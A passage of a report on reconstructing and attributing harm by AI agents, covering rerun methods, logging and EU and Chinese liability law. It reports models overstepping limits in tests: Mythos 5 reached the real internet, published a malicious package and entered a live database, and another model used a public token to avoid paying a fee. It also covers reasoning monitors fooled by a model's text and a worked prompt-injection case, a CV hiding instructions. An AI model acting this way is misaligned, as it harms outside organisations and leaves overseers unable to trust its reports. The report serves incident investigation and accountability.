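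| Explaining the choice | Everything in the model's context at that moment; written reasoning; the same model version, for tests | The main agent treated text from a stranger's CV as an instruction |

### Listing the actions

Some of the best-documented cases come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the real internet during such exercises and entered the systems of three organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed.

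In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. A later assessment by Anthropic, from September, numbers them, which makes it possible to follow the run:

- At action 30, the model reached the internet with credentials it had found inside the exercise.
- Between actions 60 and 69, it settled on a plan to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. A document in the exercise showed that a user at the fictional target regularly installed a package whose name nobody had registered.
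- From action 85 to action 560, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and briefly tried to get money to pay for one.
- Around action 1,400, it published the package, which 15 real systems then installed.
- By action 1,560, it had used credentials leaked by one of those systems, a security company's scanner, to enter that company's live database.

This list could only come from Anthropic's transcript. PyPI removed the package within about an hour. Its records could show an upload and an account, but not the hundreds of actions that led to them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

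Anthropic had to find the right transcripts before it could list any actions. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and identified all three incidents the next day among 141,006 stored runs. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. It found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

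The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. One person would have needed about 77 years to review them, at one minute per transcript and 2,000 working hours a year. The wider search found the same four intrusions and no others of similar severity.

The fourth intrusion happened in January 2026, so its transcript was at least six months old when Anthropic found it. A company that deleted such records after six months, the minimum retention period for logs in both the EU and China, would probably have lost it.

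### Finding the step that caused the harm

A complete list of actions does not show which one determined the outcome. Researchers usually look for that action by asking whether a different one would have changed the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) treats the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

The study's dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by people and others by an algorithm. For each of 184 failures, annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explained their choice in plain language. The researchers then asked language models to identify the agent and step from the logs. The best reported accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

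These results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better. But at 14% accuracy, a method picks the wrong step about six times in seven, so an investigator could use it only to suggest where to start reading. The dataset also contains only failed tasks. In the recruiting leak, the recruiter may have received a good shortlist, so a program that looks for the cause of a failure would have no failure to analyze until someone identified the email as the problem.

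The definition is open to argument. In the recruiting example, the leak would not have happened if sub-agent 2 had left the hidden instructions out of its summary, or if the main agent had ignored them. Choosing the earliest error assigns the fault to sub-agent 2. But a company trying to prevent another leak might do better to fix the main agent, because only it can send email.

The run by Mythos 5 has even more candidates. Anthropic could point to action 30, when the model reached the internet, to the decision to publish a package, or to the publication itself. The misconfiguration came before all of these and would not show up as a mistake in a list of the model's actions. To find it, investigators need to see the network settings and the arrangements between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and Anthropic thinks clear limits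 might have kept the model off the internet.

Anthropic nevertheless worked under favourable conditions, because each run involved a single copy of Claude and the company held the transcript. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If an applicant's own agent had written CV 187 and submitted it to the staffing firm, the step that introduced the hidden text might appear only in a log held by someone the firm had never dealt with.

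### Running the agent again

An investigator who suspects a particular step will want to repeat the task to see whether the harm recurs. One method is playback, in which software feeds the stored model outputs and tool results through the harness again. This reproduces the original sequence but cannot show what the agent would have done under other conditions. Investigators have to rerun the agent to learn that, with the model generating new outputs, and the result may differ from the original run.

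One reason is random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one of them at random. Suppose the chance of making the same choice again is 99% at each call to the model. If the calls are independent, a task with 50 calls will follow the same path with a probability of

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

For a run of 1,881 calls, the probability falls to about six in a billion. Turning off random sampling helps, but hosted models can still give slightly different outputs because servers process requests in changing groups, which affects how calculations are rounded.

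The model may also have changed. A provider can replace the model behind an agent, and a developer can retire an old version or never release one, as with the early version of Opus 4.6. An outside investigator would then have to ask the developer for access. METR's planned review of the July incidents was to include access to the transcripts and permission to run the models involved.

Finally, the agent's environment changes as people edit web pages, databases fill up, and others react to what the agent did. PyPI has removed the malicious package, and repeating an attack on real companies would be irresponsible anyway. For reruns of more than one step, Anthropic therefore had another Claude model invent plausible tool results. It warns that these may not match the original conditions closely enough to produce representative behaviour.

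Investigators can learn something useful without repeating a run exactly. They can restore the stored context from just before a suspicious action, run the model from there many times, and count how often the action recurs. They can then change one detail and count again. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten reruns will show nothing wrong (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and investigators need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

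Such reruns corrected an early conclusion about an internal research model. The model had entered one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When researchers later restarted the run from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack. The log had accurately recorded that the model stopped, but it may have stopped by chance.

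Reruns can also show how much an agent's own earlier actions influence the next one. Researchers inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An investigator who stored only the final request and the text just before it would miss this effect.

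The full context can be hard to recover, because harnesses shorten it during long tasks. In the Mythos 5 run, the harness shortened it twice, at about actions 870 and 1,690. After the second shortening, when researchers asked, the model was much more likely to acknowledge that it might be affecting real systems. A log therefore needs to preserve both the original messages and the shortened text as the model received it.

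### What written reasoning can prove

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts can make investigators too confident about why it acted. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, with the same transcript but new test results, the company withdrew that explanation and accepted that it had inferred the model's beliefs too confidently from the model's own statements.

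Researchers showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but it had explained them away or not addressed whether the system was real.

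They also changed the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from there. When they strengthened the signs of a real network just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test environment in roughly 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

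However, when a line in the tool output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Its understanding of its surroundings therefore had some influence on its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Asking the model about its actions afterwards has similar limits. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the actions were having a real impact. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. An investigator who asks only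 once could therefore get an answer that acknowledges possible harm or one that does not.

Training can make written reasoning less reliable. If a developer penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them. An investigator who read only the reasoning would then overestimate how much the model had improved. Investigators therefore need to know whether the developer penalised what the model wrote in order to judge how far to trust a reasoning trace, and only the developer's training records are likely to show that.

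Misleading reasoning can also defeat software that searches logs for misbehaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's text led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. Monitors that block actions while the agent is running caught these behaviours reliably.

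Written reasoning is still worth keeping. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran the scenario with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This result agrees with the model's written explanation, which makes the explanation fairly convincing.

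Statements against the model's apparent interest also carry more weight than excuses. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". This shows the risk had come up in its reasoning before it published the package, whether or not one believes its later claims about a simulation.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it runs. Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with one tool that describes these states in sentences and another that measures how closely they match the states that normally precede a particular word. The results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Few outside investigators could use these tools, which require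 access to the model itself.

### Who noticed the incidents

Anthropic found the four intrusions by searching its own records. The table shows that other incidents differ in who noticed them and how quickly.

| Incident | Who noticed | Records used | Delay | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions by Claude models, the earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic | Stored transcripts of tests | Up to about three months | Why Mythos 5 continued despite signs that its targets were real |
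| Intrusion by an early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Anthropic | Transcripts missed by the first search | At least six months | The model's reasons, which Anthropic had not studied in depth by September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | The company's test records; the police website then confirmed the tip | 72 days | Why the model chose to submit the form |
| Deletion of PocketOS's database, April 2026 | The customer, through the outage | The hosting company's record of the command; the agent's session | Almost none | Whether the agent's later explanation was accurate |

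Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which credits the date to TechCrunch. The police already had a record of the tip, but their system had marked it as spam, and they looked for it only after Anthropic contacted them. The police gave 7 October as the date of that contact, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October.

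The records partly explain what the model did. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description, and it left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The company adds that further analysis may change this view, a sensible caution after its experience with Mythos 5.

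The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on outside servers, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Bot Mutiny describes one case in which Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying.

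Anthropic did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified the government agencies involved, so they could check their own server records. Other outsiders, without those records, have to rely on the company's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that works on AI oversight, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

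In another case, the outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, noticed the problem. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, which was the institute's normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August, and a second, independent report appeared alongside Anthropic's assessment in October. Two organisations could therefore examine the same runs, which checks the explanation better than a company's review of its own model.

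Google's case took longer to become public. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during an apparently misconfigured test. Irregular, the company involved in Anthropic's incidents, ran the test. The models reportedly took no data. Google disclosed the incident in September, about four months later, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google maintains that the model stopped each time. An outsider would need the transcripts or the three companies' server logs to check that claim and to see what the model did before it stopped.

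Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

All of these cases arose in tests or internal company use, so they fall largely outside laws on monitoring products after release. Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems on the market, not a developer's cybersecurity exercises. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties that may apply, but the companies found most of these incidents in records they had chosen to keep. Their disclosures are therefore little evidence of how well an ordinary provider of a recruiting agent, with a smaller staff and fewer stored transcripts, could reconstruct an incident.

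The PocketOS deletion is closer to ordinary commercial use. Railway, the hosting company, said it could identify the command but not the reason for it. The customer had to rely mainly on the agent's own explanation, written after the deletion. The Mythos 5 experiments give further reason to doubt such explanations, because a small change in how researchers presented a question could double the rate at which the model admitted harm.

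The delays differ because some incidents are noticed sooner than others. A deleted database stops a business from working, so people start investigating while the records are fresh. Copying data or submitting a false form leaves everything running, and may go unnoticed until somebody searches the logs or a victim complains. The recruiting leak was an incident of this second kind.

### The recruiting leak with the legal minimum

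Suppose the recruiting agent's provider interpreted its duties narrowly. It logged the request to send the email of 3 March 2028 and the mail service's reply, but not which CV each summary came from, and it deleted both entries after six months. The applicant complains on 4 December, and two days later the staffing firm finds the sent message.

The list of actions now has one item, and the message does not show whether the agent or a recruiter sent it.

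An investigator can find the harmful step only if the firm still has the applicants' CVs and their text can be searched for the address that received the data. A text search also finds white-on-white text, so CV 187 would turn up within minutes. The match would be strong evidence, since a recruiter who attached the wrong file by accident would be unlikely to send it to an address hidden in an applicant's CV. It would not show which summary contained the instructions or whether the agent had received any warning against following them.

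If the firm has already deleted rejected applicants' CVs, the search finds nothing, and the investigator is left with the email alone.

The provider could still try to explain the agent's behaviour by giving the agent CV 187 in a closed test. It would need the model, system prompt and settings in use that morning, which only the deleted log could have identified. Suppose the provider tests the most likely version and the agent obeys the hidden text in 20 of 100 runs. That would show that the attack could work on that version, but not that it happened that way on 3 March. A result of zero would be just as hard to interpret, because the provider might have tested the wrong version.

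### The same leak with fuller records

Now suppose the provider and the mail company have adopted the main proposals for logs, identifiers and receipts. The provider logged all five entries for the email, stored the texts they point to, and kept the agent's written reasoning. The agent added an instance identifier to the email. When the agent sent a file to an address the firm had never used, a rule preserved the whole trace and raised an alert, which nobody reviewed.

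The investigation in December could then go as follows:

1. The staffing firm opens the sent message and finds the instance identifier in its header, which leads the provider to task 4471.
2. The provider exports the complete trace. The mail company's signed receipt matches the time and the contents of the request, so both companies' records show the same email. A copy of the log's fingerprint held by a third party confirms that nobody has edited the trace since the morning of the leak.
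3. The trace lists every CV the agent opened, every summary and every tool call. It contains one email to an outside address.
4. The entry for that email shows that summary 12 was in the model's context. Another entry links summary 12 to CV 187, where the stored text contains the instructions.
5. The main agent's written reasoning refers to a request in the summary to forward the file. This supports the explanation, but the investigator does not rely on it alone.

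To test the explanation, the provider restores the stored context from just before the email and runs the model 100 times in a closed environment. Suppose the model tries to send the email in 38 runs. The provider then deletes only the attacker's instructions from summary 12 and runs the model another 100 times, and it never tries to send the email. With no cases in 100 runs, the true rate without the instructions is probably below about 3%, so the instructions made a large difference.

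The provider can test the sub-agent in the same way. If it passes the hidden instructions on in 60 of 100 runs, and the main agent obeys them in 38% of the runs in which it receives them, the attack as a whole succeeds in about

0.60 × 0.38 ≈ 0.23, or 23% of cases.

Halving either rate would halve the number of leaks. Preventing the main agent from writing to unknown addresses would stop this attack at its last step, however often the sub-agent passed on the instructions.

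These tests still need the model version that was running in March, which the provider rents from another company. If that company has retired it by December, the provider can list the agent's actions and trace the email back to CV 187, but it can test the explanation only on a different model. The result would show how a newer version behaves, so the cause of the original choice would be less certain.

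Even with the right model, the tests would not show why it followed the instructions in 38 runs but not in the other 62, or what in its training made it so easy to mislead. Anthropic, with full access to its own models and training data, looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. A staffing firm's provider should not expect to get further with a model it did not build.

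## Attribution: from an agent's action to a responsible party

Knowing how the hidden text in CV 187 led to the email leaves open who is responsible for the leak. Attribution requires three links: from the action to the running agent, from that agent to a person or firm, and from that person or firm to legal responsibility. Any one of these links can be missing even if the other two are established.

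### Four hard cases

| Case | Action to running agent | Agent to person or firm | Person or firm to legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents share one account | Breaks | Holds | Usually holds |
| A thief uses an agent's credential | Points to the wrong agent | Points to the wrong firm | Open to dispute |
| Agents from different firms work in a chain | Holds only if the right firm kept its log | Weakens with each hand-over | Open to dispute |
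| Someone runs an agent privately on a downloaded model | Often holds, at least as far as an account | Breaks | Usually clear once the person is known |

Suppose the staffing firm runs its recruiting, scheduling and invoicing agents on one API key. The mail company's record of 3 March would show the key and the time, but not which agent sent the applicants' details. The firm needs to know that to switch off the right agent and complain to the right provider. It hardly matters to an applicant who wants compensation from the firm, because the firm runs all three agents.

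A stolen credential is more dangerous, because the record can look complete and still be wrong. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes API keys as a main target of state-sponsored hackers, since one key often gives lasting and broad access. If a thief used the recruiting agent's key, the mail company's log would point to the staffing firm. The firm's own agent trace would not be enough to clear it, and the firm might share the blame if it had left the key unprotected.

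In the PocketOS deletion, where the agent itself took the token, the first two links can be established because the session identifies the agent and the customer it acted for. The dispute is over the third link. Even a perfect log would not settle how to divide the loss between the customer, whose file contained the token, and the hosting company that accepted it.

In a chain, the recruiting agent might pass candidates to a background-checking company's agent, which calls another firm's translation agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka observe that such chains seldom verify trust cryptographically or assign accountability explicitly. Reid and colleagues add that some failures arise from the interaction between agents, which no single organisation's controls can address. Logs may also be missing. If four firms are involved and each independently has an 80% chance of still holding a usable log, the chance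 that all four do is about 41% (0.8⁴).

When a private agent runs on a downloaded model, the information missing is usually the operator's name. The legal question is fairly simple if the operator ordered the harm. If the agent acted without direction, as Shambaugh thought most likely in the Matplotlib case, a court would have to ask whether the operator had supervised it with reasonable care.

### How records become evidence

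A party that relies on a log in court normally has to show where it came from, that nobody has changed it, and what its entries mean. For the recruiting leak, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The provider stops scheduled deletion and copies the trace, together with the texts it points to.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the copy and writes down who handles it from then on. Lawyers call this the chain of custody.
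3. An expert compares the trace with outside records, such as the mail company's.
4. The expert explains how the software writes each entry and which events it leaves out.
5. The judge decides how much weight the log deserves.

Judges in most EU countries weigh evidence freely, so they can consider an unsigned log but may give it less weight. The EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic signatures and similar services stops courts from rejecting a document merely because it is electronic. Courts must also presume that a "qualified" time stamp, issued by an approved company, shows the right time and that the stamped data have not changed. If the provider had stamped its log this way every hour, anyone who alleged later tampering would have to prove it.

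### The revised Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives some injured people a way to obtain such records. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

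Several rules make it easier to hold a firm liable for harm caused by an agent. A company that puts its own brand on another company's agent counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, which would probably include the underlying model, can also be liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and a security weakness can be a defect.

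The rules on evidence work in stages:

1. The injured person sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. On request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
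4. The injured person must still prove the damage and its cause. The court presumes the cause if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
5. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the injured person shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the directive's preamble, disclosure can include new documents compiled from existing records, so a provider might have to produce a readable timeline of one task instead of handing over two million events. The preamble's examples of excessive difficulty include having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. That should help people harmed by agents, since even Anthropic could not fully explain what its own model had done.

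The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The preamble excludes privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial loss as sole grounds for a claim, and distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data. The applicants therefore could not claim under the directive for the leak itself, nor could PocketOS claim for its database. A person whose family photos an agent had deleted could claim, unless a free backup existed.

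ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which it says are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. Its example is JPMorgan, whose clients bear the losses its agent causes. The directive forbids contracts that exclude liability for the harms it covers, but that ban does not apply to clauses about investment losses.

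### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Fewer than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law, on 8 October, and published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

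If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state. National laws will differ even after every country has implemented the directive. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this wording.

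### Whether a missing log counts against its keeper

Under the directive, the answer depends on why the log is missing.

- **The provider has the log but withholds it.** If it defies a disclosure order, the court presumes a defect.
- **The system could not record what the law required.** The preamble expressly mentions this case as a ground for presuming a defect. The requirement must be a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The presumption would not help against a general coding agent with no logging duty, or against an older design that is exempt from Article 12 of the AI Act.
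- **The provider lawfully deleted the log before anyone complained.** The log is no longer at its disposal, so failing to produce it should not trigger the presumption. The injured person could still argue that proof was excessively difficult, but would need other evidence that a defect was likely.
- **The provider destroyed the log to keep it out of court.** The directive leaves sanctions to national law. German courts, for example, can accept the other side's account of a document that a party destroyed for this purpose.

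Lawful deletion of logs will probably be the most common problem. People have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to sue generally ends ten years after the product reached the market. Someone injured on 3 March 2028 who learned all of this that day could sue until March 2031, two and a half years after the provider could have deleted the log.

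Other laws put more pressure on whoever holds the records. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation responsible for the data has to prove its security measures were appropriate, so missing records can weaken its defence. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant who suspected discrimination had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a national court could take the employer's refusal to give her any information into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

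### Who can demand the logs

Authorities have the broadest powers to obtain records and information. Market surveillance authorities can demand the logs of high-risk systems from providers, and data protection authorities can order the staffing firm and its provider to supply information. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has also let prosecutors and courts order many online services in other member states to produce stored data for criminal cases, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Prosecutors and courts could use this regulation to ask who opened the mailbox that received the applicants' details.

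Civil courts can order disclosure under the Product Liability Directive only from a party to the case. National law determines whether they can order it from others or before a lawsuit begins. An injured person who sued only the agent's provider could not rely on the directive to obtain the mail company's delivery record.

Outside court, injured people have the weakest rights to an agent's records. The GDPR lets them request a copy of their own data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why employees had looked at his data, but not normally who they were. An applicant could use this case to argue for access to the times when the agent opened and sent their CV, but not to a trace containing other people's CVs. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them, which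 would cover a rejected application but not a leaked CV.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped individuals and companies whose claims were based on fault rather than a product defect. It could therefore have covered discrimination and other harms outside the Product Liability Directive, wherever national law already allowed compensation for them.

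The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system even before a lawsuit, if the company had refused a request from the person harmed. Courts could also have ordered the company to preserve evidence. If it disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

A second presumption linked the company's fault to the system's output. The court could apply it if the claimant proved the fault and showed that the output had caused the harm, and if the link between fault and output was reasonably likely. For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches counted as fault, including poor training data, weak cybersecurity and inadequate human oversight. Failure to log was not one of them, so missing logs would have mattered mainly through the rules on disclosure.

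In the leak case, the power to preserve evidence would have come too late, because the log disappeared three months before anyone complained. The presumption of causation might have helped more if the applicants could show that the provider had neglected the risk of hidden instructions.

The proposal still has supporters. In a European Parliament debate in October, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendment, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That reply is weak on compensation, because the Act sets duties and fines but gives injured people no right to damages.

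### Real names and unsettled liability in China

China's rules make it easier to connect an account to a person. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide internet access, phone lines, messaging or publishing services to obtain users' real identities, and to refuse service to those who withhold them. The deep-synthesis provisions require providers to verify users by phone number, identity number or similar means before letting them publish. Since July 2025, a voluntary state-run service has offered a digital identity that people can use instead of giving each platform their name and number.

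China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security bodies when they investigate crimes or protect national security. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when these bodies lawfully collect data. It also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, so a European investigation of a chain that includes a Chinese agent could lack that agent's data.

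Real-name registration strengthens only the link from an account to a person. It does not show whether the registered user, an agent or someone using a stolen account performed the action, and a shared company account may be traced to whichever employee opened it.

The last link is unsettled. Reed Smith describes responsibility as spread among the agent's developer, the model provider, the company that deploys the agent and the employee who uses it. The firm thinks existing Chinese rules on agency, joint liability and product liability do not clearly settle who is liable. It recommends contract clauses as a stopgap, such as warranties against hidden backdoors, indemnities for losses caused by AI, and caps on liability for output that nobody reviewed. These clauses can divide a loss among the companies that signed them but do not bind an applicant whose data leaked.

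Employers in China are generally liable for harm their staff cause at work, and can recover money from an employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Reed Smith advises companies to ban unapproved agents in their employee handbooks and to register a responsible person for each approved one, partly to limit the company's liability. Logs could then become evidence against an employee who broke the ban. For leaks of personal data, however, the Personal Information Protection Law makes the company that handles the data liable unless it proves it was not at fault. The company would therefore need good records to defend itself, more than the person whose data leaked would need them to make a claim.

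### The case for better logs

The argument that better logs produce better accountability rests on five premises:

1. Better logs let investigators establish what an agent did and which step caused the harm.
2. Those who decide about responsibility can obtain the logs and have reason to trust them.
3. The logs lead to a person or firm.
4. The law makes that person or firm answerable for this kind of harm.
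5. The prospect of having to answer makes companies more careful.

The evidence for the first premise is good, although a log may not explain why a model made a particular choice. Authorities have reasonable access to logs, but injured people have poor access. Tracing an agent to a person or firm works for commercial agents but often fails for private ones. The legal premise is easier to overlook, but no improvement in logging would bring the applicants' leak within the Product Liability Directive. The effect on companies' behaviour is plausible, but it raises a serious objection.

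A company that expects its logs to be used as evidence against it has a reason to record less. Suppose a provider faces ten claims a year, each for €50,000, and its product was defective in six of them. If it keeps full logs, the claimants win those six and it pays €300,000. If its logs are sparse, they can prove only two and it pays €100,000, which saves it €200,000 a year.

The law can reverse this incentive, but only for records it requires. If courts presume a defect whenever required logs are missing, a provider that cannot rebut the presumption without them may lose all ten claims and pay €500,000. Full logs then save it €200,000. They also protect a company against false accusations, for instance after someone steals its credential. The presumption does not cover optional details such as the model's written reasoning, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against keeping them.

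Another objection is that logs record a chain of events but don't establish fault. The five entries for the leaked email show that the agent followed instructions from a CV, but not whether a careful provider would have blocked the email. To judge that, a court needs to know how common such attacks were, what safeguards competitors used and how much those safeguards cost.

Judgments about fault depend on what people knew and did, which logs can also record. If the log shows that an alert went off on 3 March and nobody opened it, the provider can hardly argue that it had no warning. Test results and change histories can show whether the provider knew that the agent followed instructions in hidden text. Logs can therefore supply much of the evidence needed to judge fault, provided companies record human decisions as well as tool calls. A court still has to decide what standard of care to apply.

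The third objection is that the law could assign liability in advance and make detailed attribution less necessary. In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes even if someone else was driving and the keeper did nothing wrong, so the victim mainly needs the number plate. The preamble to the Product Liability Directive calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. If the firm that deploys an agent always had to pay for the harm it caused, an applicant would not need to know about CV 187 or summary 12. The idea has some support in the industry. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

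Defenders of logging can answer that someone still has to show that this agent caused this harm, just as a person hit by a driver has to identify the car. The firm that pays also needs records to recover money from the provider, and the provider needs them to prevent another leak. But the objection seems right about compensation. Assigning liability in advance would probably help the applicants more than a complete trace, because the firm could no longer avoid paying by disputing how the leak happened. Detailed logs would then mainly help companies divide the cost among themselves and fix the agent.

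### Who could answer for the leak

The applicants' most promising claim is under the GDPR, which provides compensation for financial loss and distress. The table compares the evidence in the two versions of the case, one with the minimum records and one with fuller records.

| Party | Possible consequence | Evidence with minimum records | What fuller records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Prosecution; damages | The address that received the data | CV 187 and the contact details submitted with it |
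| Staffing firm | Damages and a fine under the GDPR | The sent email with its attachment | Proof that the agent sent it, and why |
| Provider | Damages and fines under the GDPR; a fine under the AI Act; a contract claim by the firm | Technical documentation, which may show whether it considered hidden instructions | The rule that allowed the email; the alert nobody reviewed; rerun results |
| Model developer | Perhaps a contract claim by the provider | Almost none | Tests of the same model version |
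| Recruiter | Normally none towards the applicants | An account name that may wrongly suggest they sent the email | An identifier showing that the agent sent it |

The applicant who complained can make a good case against the staffing firm without the agent's log. The sent email and the fraudulent message show that the data left the firm's account and that someone misused the data. The applicant would still have to prove a loss or real distress. If the applicant shows that a breach of the GDPR caused this harm, the firm escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. The firm also bears the burden of showing that its security was appropriate.

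The deleted log therefore hurts the staffing firm more than the applicant. If the firm pays, it can claim back the provider's share, but it has to show what the provider did wrong. If only the minimum records exist, the firm has to rely on the contract, the technical documentation and perhaps a test on CV 187. The best evidence against the provider would come from fuller records kept by the provider itself, which would show the rule that let the agent email strangers without approval and the alert that nobody reviewed.

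An authority could also act against the provider. Breaches of a provider's main duties under the AI Act carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But if the provider logged the request and the result and kept those logs for six months, the authority would have to argue that Articles 12 and 19 required more. An applicant who became ill from the stress could try to claim under the Product Liability Directive, with a medical diagnosis as evidence of harm.

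The model's developer would probably not have to pay, because language models are known to be vulnerable to hidden instructions and the provider chose to connect the model to an email tool. The attacker bears the most blame, but may have used a false name and a disposable mailbox. Police would have to ask the mailbox's operator for connection records, and by December 2028 those records may also have expired.
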